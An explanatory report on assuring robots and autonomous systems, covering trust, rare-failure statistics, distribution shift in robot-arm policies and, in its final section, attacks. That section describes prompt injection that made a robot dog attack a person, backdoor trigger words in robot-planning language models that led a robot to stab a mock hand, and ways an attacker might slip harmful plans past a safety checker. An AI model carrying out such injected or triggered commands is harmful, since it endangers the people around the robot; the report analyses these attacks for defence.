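# Assuring robots and autonomous systems in changing environments: confidence in adaptation before deployment

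## What does it mean for a robot to be trustworthy when its surroundings keep changing?

A robotic and autonomous system (RAS) is a machine that acts in the physical world with little or no moment-to-moment human control. The term covers the machine's hardware, its software, and the services behind it, such as maps, data links and remote staff. Examples include robotaxis, delivery robots that carry groceries along pavements, and factory robots that work beside people without a cage around them. Before such a machine goes to work, somebody has to be satisfied that it is safe enough. This usually means writing down what the machine must do, testing it, and showing them the results. But after testing, roads, weather and people's habits change, suppliers replace software, and attackers find new methods, so a robot that did well in its tests may face a rather different job months later.

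Kelly (2018), in *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, described an RAS as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. In a robotaxi, cameras and lasers detect a shape at the kerb, software classifies it as a cyclist and predicts her path, a planner selects a lower speed, and the brakes slow the car. Understanding and deciding depend heavily on AI, especially machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by engineers. Change can disrupt any of the four steps. Mud on a lens degrades sensing, and the classifier may misidentify a new kind of electric scooter. When the city alters a junction, the planner's map becomes out of date. Worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance.

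Designers deal with part of this by limiting where and when the machine works. The operational design domain is the set of conditions it is meant to work in, including place, weather, traffic and use. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at any hour, in any weather except snow. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) observed in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that most automated driving systems being considered for deployment depend on defining this domain carefully, because it keeps the task of specifying correct behaviour manageable.

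A minimal risk condition is the stable state that a system tries to reach when it cannot continue its task. For a factory arm, that often means stopping where it is, but the right state for a car is less obvious. UN draft text from 2026, as summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, allows a car to come to a full stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot, in each case with the parking brake on.

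### Trust, trustworthiness, assurance and acceptance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves reliance. People often confuse the two in everyday speech, which causes trouble in this field. A passenger who dozes off in a robotaxi after ten smooth rides trusts it, but she has learned almost nothing from those rides about failures that happen once in a million miles. Someone else may refuse to get into a car with an excellent record. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) treats trustworthiness as the outcome of an objective assessment against suitable standards. It considers the user's trust separately, but warns that a mismatch between the two can have serious consequences.

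The same researchers sorted the qualities that other writers had proposed into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability", which is roughly how easily a regulator can inspect and understand the system. They include adaptation under robustness, which covers how easily a system adapts to new environments and how easily its makers can modify it. They define a trustworthiness quality as a property that promotes reliance or enables adoption in the view of stakeholders. This definition is weak because a soothing voice might do that for a robotaxi with poor brakes. It is safer to keep the requirement that a trustworthy system deserves trust.

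How much reliance a system deserves depends on its surroundings as well as on the system itself. Suppose a company thoroughly tests a delivery robot on pavements where people only walk, and the city then allows electric scooters onto those pavements. The robot's software is unchanged and its test reports are still accurate, but it now deserves less reliance. A claim that a robot is trustworthy is therefore incomplete without the task, the conditions and the length of time it covers. Engineers have decent methods for dealing with the task and the conditions, but the length of time is harder.

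Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system has a stated property. Acceptance is the decision to permit, buy, insure, use or live alongside a system. Good assurance may lead to acceptance but does not guarantee it. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that people will trust a system to behave safely only if they can see that it does, so people may not trust a safe system if they cannot observe its safety. People also often accept things they do not trust when the alternative is inconvenient.

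### The TIGARS project and its three questions

One concern of TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project that ran from 2018 to 2020, was how long a system stays trustworthy. Kelly's slides from September 2018 list it among the first five demonstrator projects of a research programme at the University of York. Kelly also listed fourteen barriers to assurance, including adaptation and risk acceptance. He asked whether engineers could reason about a robot's learning before the robot went into operation or only while it was running.

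Adelard, a London firm that specialises in safety assurance, led TIGARS, working with City University in London, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the Japanese company Witz. According to Adelard's project page, *TIGARS*, the UK Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure partly funded the project, and the team ran trials with a full experimental vehicle and a small radio-controlled car. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) presents the results in eight technical notes and organises the assurance of an autonomous vehicle around three questions.

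- **How much trust does the system need?** A slow shuttle on a closed site needs less than a car that drives itself on a motorway. The answer also depends on what else would stop if the system did. A city that has come to rely on one fleet could lose much of its transport in an afternoon.
- **Is it trustworthy enough at the start?** Here the evidence comes from testing, simulation and analysis of the design. Bloomfield and colleagues judged that the techniques then available for verifying machine-learning components were too immature to support claims about how those components would behave.
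- **Will it remain trustworthy?** They broke this into claims about people and procedures: that somebody will notice when a change is necessary, that the agreed change will be adequate, that somebody will carry it out, and that the arrangements for holding people to account will work.

A test engineer can examine a vehicle today to judge whether it is trustworthy at the start. Nobody can examine next year's vehicle, so evidence that it will remain trustworthy has to concern the organisation that will look after it. This is why the project is interested in an international standard for "open systems", which are systems whose boundaries, functions and structure change over time and look different to different stakeholders.

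### Three routes of adaptation

Adaptation means any change in response to new conditions, whoever or whatever makes it. It can happen by three routes, which differ in speed and in who can check the change before it takes effect.

The quickest way for a robot to adapt is to adjust itself during operation. Designers plan many of these adjustments in advance, such as a robotaxi slowing down in heavy rain, and can test them beforehand like any other function. But when a robot learns a new behaviour in the field, people may have no chance to inspect it before the robot uses it. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of drones that use machine learning to acquire new manoeuvres for landing in uncertain winds, and they ask how anyone should specify what a drone must do in situations beyond the limits of its training.

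The makers can also update the software. An update may take weeks to prepare, which leaves time for testing and for a regulator to review it, but it can then reach every vehicle in a fleet almost at once, along with any mistake in it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that suppliers also update machine-learning components, with effects unknown to the developers of the complete system. A robotaxi company might receive a better pedestrian detector from a supplier and find that the planner, which its engineers had tuned to the old detector, now brakes too late or too often.

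Finally, the operators can restrict or reorganise the service without changing the robot. They can close a district to the robotaxis during a festival, lower the top speed, put more staff on remote support, or take the delivery robots off the pavement when schools let out. A factory manager can put the cage back. These measures are crude, but people understand them, and they work even when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong.

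A single breakdown can involve more than one of these routes. Bloomfield and colleagues analyzed a fictional parcel service in which a customer loads a package onto a driverless vehicle and requests delivery by smartphone. If the vehicle stops on the way, the operations staff try to restart it. If that fails, they send another vehicle, and if the cause is serious, they ask the developers for a correction. The first description of the service had eight main specifications, and the team added more than twenty after checking it against a set of requirements for responding to failure. The example is small and fictional, so the numbers prove little in general. But the team found that the first description lacked several important functions even though it already provided for the restart and the replacement vehicle.

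### The thesis on acceptance

In their note on open systems for the collection, Makoto Takeyama and Yoshiki Kinoshita of Kanagawa University argue that society will accept robots and autonomous systems only if stakeholders are confident, before deployment, about three things: how the systems "are going to adapt to changes in future", how failures will be dealt with, and who will be accountable for them. A stakeholder is anyone with a right, share or interest in the system, including people who never chose to use it. The project overview makes a shorter version of this claim, which covers only autonomous vehicles and omits failures and accountability.

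The part about *adaptation* concerns the routes just described: what may change, who may change it, and how they will know to change it. It does not require anyone to predict the robot's future behaviour, just as a person can be confident in how a hospital will handle a new disease without knowing what the disease will be.

Takeyama and Kinoshita include *failure response* because they regard failures as inevitable in these systems, even with the best engineering. Stakeholders therefore need to know beforehand what will happen when one occurs, including which responses are automated, when people step in, and what operators and developers will do to prevent a recurrence.

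*Accountability* means that somebody must explain a failure and provide a remedy to those it harmed. Takeyama and Kinoshita argue that accountability for potential failures is the main basis on which people will accept a robot or autonomous system, because assurance about the future cannot be perfect.

That last argument is slightly in tension with the rest of the thesis. A passenger might know nothing about software updates and still ride happily because she is sure of compensation if the car injures her. If most people are like her, confidence in adaptation is less necessary than the thesis suggests, and a good insurance policy would give them much of the reassurance they need. Others will feel that no payment makes up for a dead child and will want to hear about the updates. The thesis is a claim about how people behave, and Takeyama and Kinoshita used it to justify a recommendation without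 support from a survey or experiment.

One requirement in the parcel study was that people should keep their confidence in the service. Bloomfield and colleagues listed it among those that the specifications could not fully meet, and concluded that it needed evaluation over the whole life of the service, especially during operation. In this worked example, then, some of the evidence for the confidence that the project wanted before deployment would become available only afterwards.

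### Who has to decide, and what

Chance and colleagues use "stakeholders" broadly to include end users and operators, regulators, developers and manufacturers, "unintended users" and, to some extent, the environment. For a robotaxi or delivery service, five groups must make a decision about a machine that someone else built.

| Stakeholder | Decision before deployment | What future change adds to it |
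|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to permit the service, where, and on what conditions | Which later changes need a fresh approval |
| Operator | Whether to buy the machines and run them, and with how many staff | Who has the authority to restrict or stop the service, and on what signs |
| Insurer | Whether to cover the service, and at what price | Whether past claims are any guide to the next version of the software |
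| User | Whether to ride, or to hand over a parcel | Whether to go on relying on it after an update or an accident |
| Bystander | Whether to put up with it on the street or object | Whom to hold responsible if it starts to behave differently |

The regulator's decision is the most formal. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and must keep monitoring and reporting its performance after deployment. The main regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's member countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth object within six months. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated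 Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but expected the true test to come from operational experience, most of which does not yet exist when a regulator has to decide.

Operators and insurers can at least negotiate. An operator can have the purchase contract require the manufacturer to give notice of updates, and an insurer can shorten the policy to six months and then reassess the risk. A user can wait until other people have tried the service. The bystander has the weakest position of the five. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a robotaxi has not signed a contract and has very likely read nothing about the car, and she may be able to influence its use only through a city council or the regulator. If she doesn't protest, it could be because she has confidence in the car, has never thought about it, or didn't know whom to contact. Anyone testing the TIGARS thesis will have to distinguish between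 these explanations.

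## Why can trustworthiness not be fully known before deployment?

Most people who decide about a robotaxi or a delivery robot have to do so before it has much of an operating record. Longer testing helps only up to a point, for three separate reasons. The worst failures are so rare that an affordable test programme may not include any, even if the machine is dangerous. Conditions in use differ from those in the tests. Both the system and people's demands on it also keep changing after the tests end.

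### Rare failures

Suppose a delivery robot makes n trips. Each trip has the same unknown probability p of ending in a serious accident, and no trip influences the next. The probability that all n trips go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck, so a clean record is evidence that p is small. By convention, statisticians discard any value of p that would have given the robot less than a 5% chance of its clean record. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

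(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trips without an accident, the upper bound is about one accident in 100 trips. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trips are too few to show that. Halving the bound would take twice as many trips, again without an accident.

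Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile is a trial, a company that wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher needs 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles without a death, which is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's test cars drove roughly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. RAND gave a slightly higher national death rate of 1.12 for 2015, which would lower the required distance to about 268 million miles.

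Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a company could drive the required distance before opening a service. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the same rule requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. But a low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low rate of deaths, because a car that is excellent at avoiding scrapes in car parks might still have a rare fault in detecting a lorry across a motorway.

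A safe car would also probably fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. A car as safe as the average human driver would cause about three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars must drive to estimate their fatality rate, rather than only show that it is below a limit. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years of driving for the same 100 cars. A company can build up very large distances by running a commercial service, but it then gets the evidence after the deployment decision it was supposed to inform, and it exposes passengers and pedestrians to risk while collecting it.

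Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement for critical flight software, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure, and even testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

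They also examined predicting reliability by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as the programmers removed six bugs. The flight requirement is equivalent to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would meet that requirement after the programmers removed 23 bugs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

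Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained why such curves flatten. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, so the remaining faults are harder to find and each repair improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without trouble. This is a problem for robots that receive regular updates. Strictly, the 275 million miles count for only one version of the software, so the count restarts after an update unless the engineers have a good argument that the change can't have made anything worse.

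In the same paper, Littlewood and Strigini showed that if an observer has no prior opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, she should put the probability of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). So if a robot has worked for a thousand hours without a serious accident, and she knows nothing else about it, she should give it an even chance of working another thousand without one.

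Engineers usually also know who built the robot and how the builder's earlier products turned out. Littlewood and Strigini considered this evidence too. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and there is no other information, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row give 90%, which is reassuring for a vacuum cleaner. But a one in ten chance that the next product misses its target is too high when the target is one fatal failure in a billion hours.

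Road vehicles do not have to meet the aircraft standard. At 25 miles per hour, the fatality rate for human drivers in the United States is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the aircraft limit of one in a billion. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken their earlier paper to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can know. They wrote that the limit depends on the system, the kind of evidence and the money available for testing. Failures must be rarer when the required safety is higher, so the amount of testing needed to demonstrate that safety rises in proportion.

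### Conditions that differ from the tests

This arithmetic assumes that the test trips are a fair sample of later trips. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a software reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. If a delivery robot completes 10,000 perfect trips in a dry summer, the rule puts its failure rate below 3 in 10,000 for dry summer trips but gives no bound for trips on wet leaves.

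Machine learning makes this harder because engineers cannot directly see which features of the training examples a model depends on, so they have to change things and observe what happens. Researchers repeatedly ran such tests on robot arms in 2025 and 2026. The program that controls such an arm is called a policy, and many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements.

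*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate. Five of the models completed more than 95% of the ordinary tasks. The researchers then varied one thing at a time, including the camera, the lighting, the layout of the objects and the arm's starting position. The camera might move back to as much as twice its original distance, swing round the scene, or turn by two to ten degrees. The table gives success rates for three of those models and for a newer one from *ΔWAM* (October 2026). The newer model ran on the finished benchmark, whose cases differ slightly from those in the first study.

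| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting position | Lighting changed | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Fei and colleagues) | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA (Fei and colleagues) | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues) | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 58.4% |

The four models are within four points of each other in the first column, but they range from 4% to 61% when the camera moves. A buyer who had seen only the ordinary results could not have known which arm to choose for a workshop where somebody might knock the camera.

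Fei and colleagues also found that a model can score well without relying on its instructions. Rewording the instructions did OpenVLA-OFT little harm, which could suggest robust language understanding, but on one group of tasks the success rate also hardly changed when they deleted the instructions. When they told models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup named in the original task, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm still tended to carry out the original task. The models had apparently learned a movement for each familiar scene.

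Results from 2026 show that the change that lowers performance most varies from model to model. In June, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reported a model that lost only 1.6 points when the lighting changed but 78.8 when the camera moved, which left it at 9.8%. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scored 69.7% with a moved camera but only 66.0% from a new starting position, a condition in which *ΔWAM* did well. On longer simulated household tasks, *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) measured 73.8% success under normal conditions. Shifting the robot's base lowered success by 7.5, 15 and 26.3 points at three increasing strengths, while lighting changes made almost no difference on average.

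In most of these tests, the change is already in place when the robot starts to move. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the change halfway through a task. They ran each simulated task twice, with identical actions up to a certain moment. One run then continued normally, while in the other the target moved, the camera shifted, an obstacle appeared, or one of five other events occurred. Because the two runs share the same history, the event accounts for the difference in average success. Across 8,000 such pairs, the success rate of each of the fourteen policies was 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points lower with the event.

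The best policy's success rate fell from 80.3% to 66.9% when it was disturbed, and it failed on 1,336 of the 6,427 tasks it had completed undisturbed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether checking the cameras more often would help by varying how many actions each policy carried out between observations. This affected the success rates, but a gap between disturbed and undisturbed performance remained at every setting.

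Simulated arms may be failing because of a quirk of the simulator, so tests on real machines matter, but they are slow and therefore small. In April, *Mask World Model* (2026) tested a real arm on four tasks, such as pouring water into a bowl and putting a book on a shelf, with 20 trials for each task and each type of change. The arm succeeded 56.3% of the time under brighter or dimmer light and 42.5% when the objects had unfamiliar colours. Overall, it kept 62% of its normal success rate, the best figure among the methods compared. In September, *WLA³* (2026) tested a real AgiBot G1 robot on six tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds. The new model succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a rival, π0.5. These figures are rough. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would leave an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate, so rare failures are hard to measure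 under distribution shift too.

None of these machines was a robotaxi, so the percentages do not carry over to vehicles, and an arm that fails to put a book on a shelf seldom hurts anyone. But for vehicles too, scoring performance under familiar conditions does not show how much worse it would be under others. Testers have to anticipate those other conditions and test them as well.

### Systems that do not stay the same

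Rarity and distribution shift would be problems even if the robot never changed. The TIGARS project was interested in IEC 62853, *Open systems dependability* (2018), an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for systems that change. The standard lists the characteristics of open systems, three of which are directly relevant to testing.

**No stakeholder understands the whole system.** According to the standard, stakeholders' understanding of an open system and its risks is never complete or certain. In *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, Vassev and Hinchey (2017) gave the example of a modern car, which can contain more than a hundred electronic control units running more than a hundred million lines of code. The manufacturer buys the units from many suppliers, so nobody knows all of the code.

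Testers choose which situations to try based on what they think might go wrong, even though they don't need to understand a car to drive it around a track. If two control units interfere with each other only when the battery is cold and the car is reversing, testers will find the problem only if they suspect it or happen to try that combination.

**Suppliers change components.** The standard lists "black box" components as a feature of open systems. Users do not know how these parts work inside and cannot control what they do, and the parts often change unpredictably. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American workshops, likewise describes autonomous systems as dependent on a deep supply chain that their developers cannot control, and on open-source software, whose weaknesses the finished system inherits.

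A warehouse might use a robot arm with a small camera on its wrist. If the supplier discontinues that camera and sends a replacement with the same resolution and plug but a lens angled a few degrees differently, the combination may fail even though the arm and the new camera both meet their specifications. In simulations by *RoboLab* (2026), successful runs were mostly those in which the wrist camera stayed close to its normal position and angle. IEC 62853 uses the term "interaction error" for a problem that comes from how parts work together when each performs as specified. The warehouse's existing test report covers only the arm with the old camera.

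**Requirements change.** The purpose and objectives of an open system also change during its life. Suppose a company tests a pavement robot for grocery deliveries. When the robot is unsure, it stops at the edge of the pavement and waits for help. The testers rightly count this as safe, since the worst a delay can do is spoil the food. Two years later, a pharmacy hires the same robots to deliver insulin. The robots and the pavement haven't changed, but a three-hour wait can now put a patient in danger. Thousands of test results marked "safe" need to be reassessed, and the original testers couldn't have known to mark them differently.

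Openness also limits testing, since nobody can test next year's system or judge it by next year's requirements. With enough money and imagination, a company could in principle measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate and test in every kind of weather, but it still wouldn't know what a camera supplier will ship in two years. Topcu and colleagues concluded that assurance is never "once and for all", and that anyone who presents an assurance argument should say how sensitive it is to changes in its context.

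According to the standard, openness is a matter of degree. Most systems have these features to some extent, though in some they are negligible. A factory arm behind a fence, with fixed software and identical spare parts, is nearly closed, so its tests stay informative for years. An operator can therefore gain some certainty by closing a system, which means freezing its software, keeping the fence and refusing new uses. But the robot then receives no improvements, including fixes for security flaws. Closing a system is also not always possible, since a robotaxi company, for example, cannot fence off a city.

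### Whether simulation and varied training data close the gap

In reply to much of this, developers can reasonably say that they can simulate the 275 million miles of driving cheaply and train robots on data so varied that little in the real world will look new.

Simulation helps a great deal in testing for rare events. Driving 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour takes 11 million hours, but 10,000 simulated cars running at ordinary speed can do it in about 46 days, and developers can repeat the test for every major update. In 1993, Butler and Finelli were more pessimistic about accelerated testing. They estimated that finding and removing the last bug that had to be fixed would take decades, even for a slow system that testers could run at a thousand times its normal speed. But their target was stricter, and they did not assume thousands of computers. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged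 in 2011 that faster and cheaper machines had made very extensive testing feasible, but added that doubt then shifts to questions such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the software correctly marks each run as a pass or a failure.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of real miles that involve some situation missing from the simulator. Let s be the rate of fatal failures in situations that the simulator contains, and m the rate in those it lacks. The real rate is

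(1 − q) × s + q × m

More simulated miles can lower the upper bound on s indefinitely, but they don't change q × m. If one real mile in ten million contains something the simulator's designers never included, and the car kills someone in a fifth of those miles, then q × m is 2 deaths per 100 million miles. That is nearly twice the human rate, even if the car is perfect in simulation. These values are invented, but they show that even a tiny missing share can dominate the result.

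A simulator can also include a situation but model it inaccurately. For example, simulated rain might dim the camera image correctly but leave no drops on the lens. This is why Adelard recommended in its TIGARS work that developers establish confidence in both the simulation's model of the vehicle's behaviour and the software that runs it before they rely on the results. Part of that confidence has to come from comparing the simulation with real driving, but there are few real fatal crashes to compare it with.

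Vassev and Hinchey suggested that developers could explore unforeseen behaviour "to some extent" by generating simulated conditions at random. They also pointed out that model checking, which verifies a system by searching the states of a mathematical model of it, doesn't help with behaviour that nobody foresaw. Random generation is better here because it can produce combinations that no engineer would have chosen. But it can only combine elements that a programmer has included, so a generator that varies only rain, traffic and the height of the sun will never produce a mattress falling off a van.

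Varied training data helps mainly with distribution shift, and the robot-arm experiments show real gains. The clearest are in lighting, where *RoboLab* found success rates of 90–100% under large changes. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) attributed a similar result to the common practice of altering the brightness and colours of training images. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) displaced objects by five centimetres in simulation and found that a policy trained on one demonstration of each task succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 79.3% for one trained on fifty.

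But the gains are uneven. The same 20,000 examples that nearly solved the camera problem raised success with a new starting position only from 21.7% to 30.3%. A year later, the *ΔWAM* model reached 96.2% on starting positions but just 60.9% on cameras. Some method has worked on each weakness, so none of them may be permanent. But a developer needs one robot with none of these weaknesses, and a complete list of weaknesses. Robots can also depend heavily on one source of information, and variety in the scene doesn't fix this. When *MolmoSpaces* covered the wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded in only 2% of attempts.

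Combinations of changes make trustworthiness harder to establish before deployment. *RoboSnap* (2026) described six physical changes for testing a real robot, such as turning off the room light and moving an object by about ten centimetres, and applied them one at a time so that the cause of any drop in performance would be clear. In a real workshop, though, several changes may happen at once. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes in simulation and found that they did more harm together than their separate effects would predict. Seven types of change can occur, alone or together, in 127 ways, even without counting differences in the size of each change.

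Training on varied conditions is useful because it enlarges the set of conditions familiar to the robot. Once developers train a robot on moved cameras, for example, a moved camera is no longer a shift from its training conditions. If the set grows to cover nearly everything the robot will meet, the remaining risk may be small enough to accept. But test scores from within the set are still poor evidence of how the robot will perform outside it. In one simulated task from *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, a policy refined by trial and error succeeded 98.7% of the time at putting a book into a caddy, but 2.0% of the time when the researchers replaced the book with a different kind of object.

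Neither method removes openness, because engineers cannot model a camera that a supplier has yet to design or learn from existing data that a pharmacy will one day want the grocery robots. Simulation does help once a change is known. If the supplier tells the warehouse's engineers about the new camera, they can model the new angle, rerun last year's scenarios overnight and find that the arm now misses the shelf. If the supplier sends the camera without notice, they will probably discover the problem only when the arm is in use.

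## What changes when someone is trying to make the robot fail?

The methods for judging rare failures assume that nobody is causing them deliberately. That assumption is reasonable for rain, which falls whether or not a robotaxi's software handles it well, but it fails when an attacker looks for the software's weaknesses and exploits them.

The hypothetical car in the simulator calculation killed someone in a fifth of its rare encounters with a situation missing from the simulator. If an attacker discovers that situation and recreates it at a junction with a painted board, every car that passes will meet it, and the expected number of deaths after ten cars is two. The chance of a death in each encounter hasn't changed, but the attacker now controls how often the encounters happen.

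The 3/n rule fails too, because trips are no longer independent. An attacker who finds something that works will repeat it, then look for something else once engineers fix it. A thousand hours without an attack may only mean that nobody has tried. The risk can also rise suddenly while the robot and the road stay the same. *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a code of practice from the British Standards Institution, warns that people package attack tools for easier use, so less skilled people can carry out attacks that once needed an expert.

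The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate for robot fleets than for houses, because fleets have a short record and a single flaw can expose all the machines on the same night. Insurers can price burglary, even though burglars choose their targets and learn from experience, because they have records of many burglaries and burglars rob houses one at a time. BSI accepts that frequency estimates may be inadequate for attacks on robots and that analysts may have to reason qualitatively.

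Bloomfield and colleagues added malicious acts to the usual list of causes in a hazard and operability study of the TIGARS experimental vehicle, a modified Yamaha golf cart. In this kind of study, a team goes through each flow of data in a machine and asks what would happen if it went wrong. The researchers assumed a capable attacker with expert knowledge of the cart, because once a vehicle is on sale, anyone can buy one and practise on it.

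### Points of attack

**Sensors and positioning.** In the golf-cart study, a camera might deliver no image because its hardware is broken or because someone has tampered with the lens, and either could cause an unnecessary emergency stop. The team recommended automatic checks that the camera feed is live and the picture usable. They also found that false data sent to the planner could make the cart drive into obstacles its lasers had detected, or apply the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. Stopping is a good fallback for random failures because it is harmless at most moments, but an attacker can wait for a moment when it is dangerous.

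Satellite positioning has a similar weakness. A receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, and a transmitter that imitates them can give it a false position, which is called spoofing. A car can check the result against its wheel rotation and camera images, so an attacker has to falsify several sources consistently.

**Signs and objects.** Road signs are an unauthenticated input to a car that reads them by camera, and anyone who can reach a sign can alter it. The British Standards Institution's revised code, *Connected automotive ecosystems* (April 2026), includes the reading of signs by computer vision in its scope clause as a form of digital communication with the outside world. Encryption can't protect a physical sign. The car can check the sign against a map, but that gives attackers a reason to target the map.

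**Instructions.** Some robots use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn a spoken or written request into a plan. In a prompt injection, an attacker slips in instructions that the model treats as legitimate. A demonstration at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026 used prompt injection on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Antipov (2026) reported in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that talking to the dog was enough to make it attack a person.

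*Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes Binghamton University research on a less visible method, which uses backdoors in language models that plan a robot's tasks. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that stays dormant until certain words appear. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a test, apparently from the same research, in which a hacked robot stabbed a mock human hand. The test was shared at the IROS 2026 robotics conference.

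Ordinary testing is nearly useless against such a backdoor. If the trigger were two words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion pairs to try, which would take 79 years at one pair a second. The researchers therefore also built PROTEA, which checks the robot's plans for danger before the robot carries them out. PROTEA doesn't need to find the trigger, because a plan to stab a hand is dangerous whatever words prompted it. An attacker who knows about the check may look for a harmful plan that seems innocent, such as leaving a pan handle over the edge of the hob.

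An attacker who takes over the robot's computer doesn't need to deceive its sensors or its language model. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to gain full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), he didn't need a password or the usual pairing step, and the method worked on the G1 EDU's software up to version 1.5.2. The roundup also describes a flaw that let strangers control other people's robot vacuums. It reports that attackers can exploit most of the robot weaknesses recorded in a new database without touching the machine, and a fence around a factory robot does little to stop such attacks.

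All of these are demonstrations by researchers. They show that an attack is possible on a particular machine, but provide very little evidence of how often anyone will attempt it on a street.

### A compromised update

Software updates are supposed to repair such flaws, but they also give an attacker a route into every machine. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the vehicle cybersecurity rule (R155), lists threats such as forged updates, software altered before the update process begins, stolen cryptographic keys, and attacks that block genuine updates.

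The usual protection is a digital signature. The manufacturer signs the software with a secret key, and the vehicle rejects any software whose signature doesn't match. The check establishes which key signed the software and that nobody has altered it since. It can't detect whether someone altered the software before the manufacturer signed it, or whether someone has stolen the key.

Suppose a company runs 2,000 robotaxis in one city. An attacker breaks into the computer where a supplier builds the software for the door controllers, and adds a few lines of code that do nothing until half past five on a certain Friday. When the supplier delivers the software, the company's engineers rerun their tests, which all pass, and sign the update. They try it on 20 cars for three days without trouble, then send it overnight to the rest, and every car checks the signature and finds it valid.

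On Friday at half past five, every door controller reports an open door. The driving software, which nobody has altered, correctly stops each car. None of the cars crashes, but 2,000 of them are now stationary in the city's rush hour, some in front of ambulances. An engineer who examined any one car on its own might still count the stop as a success.

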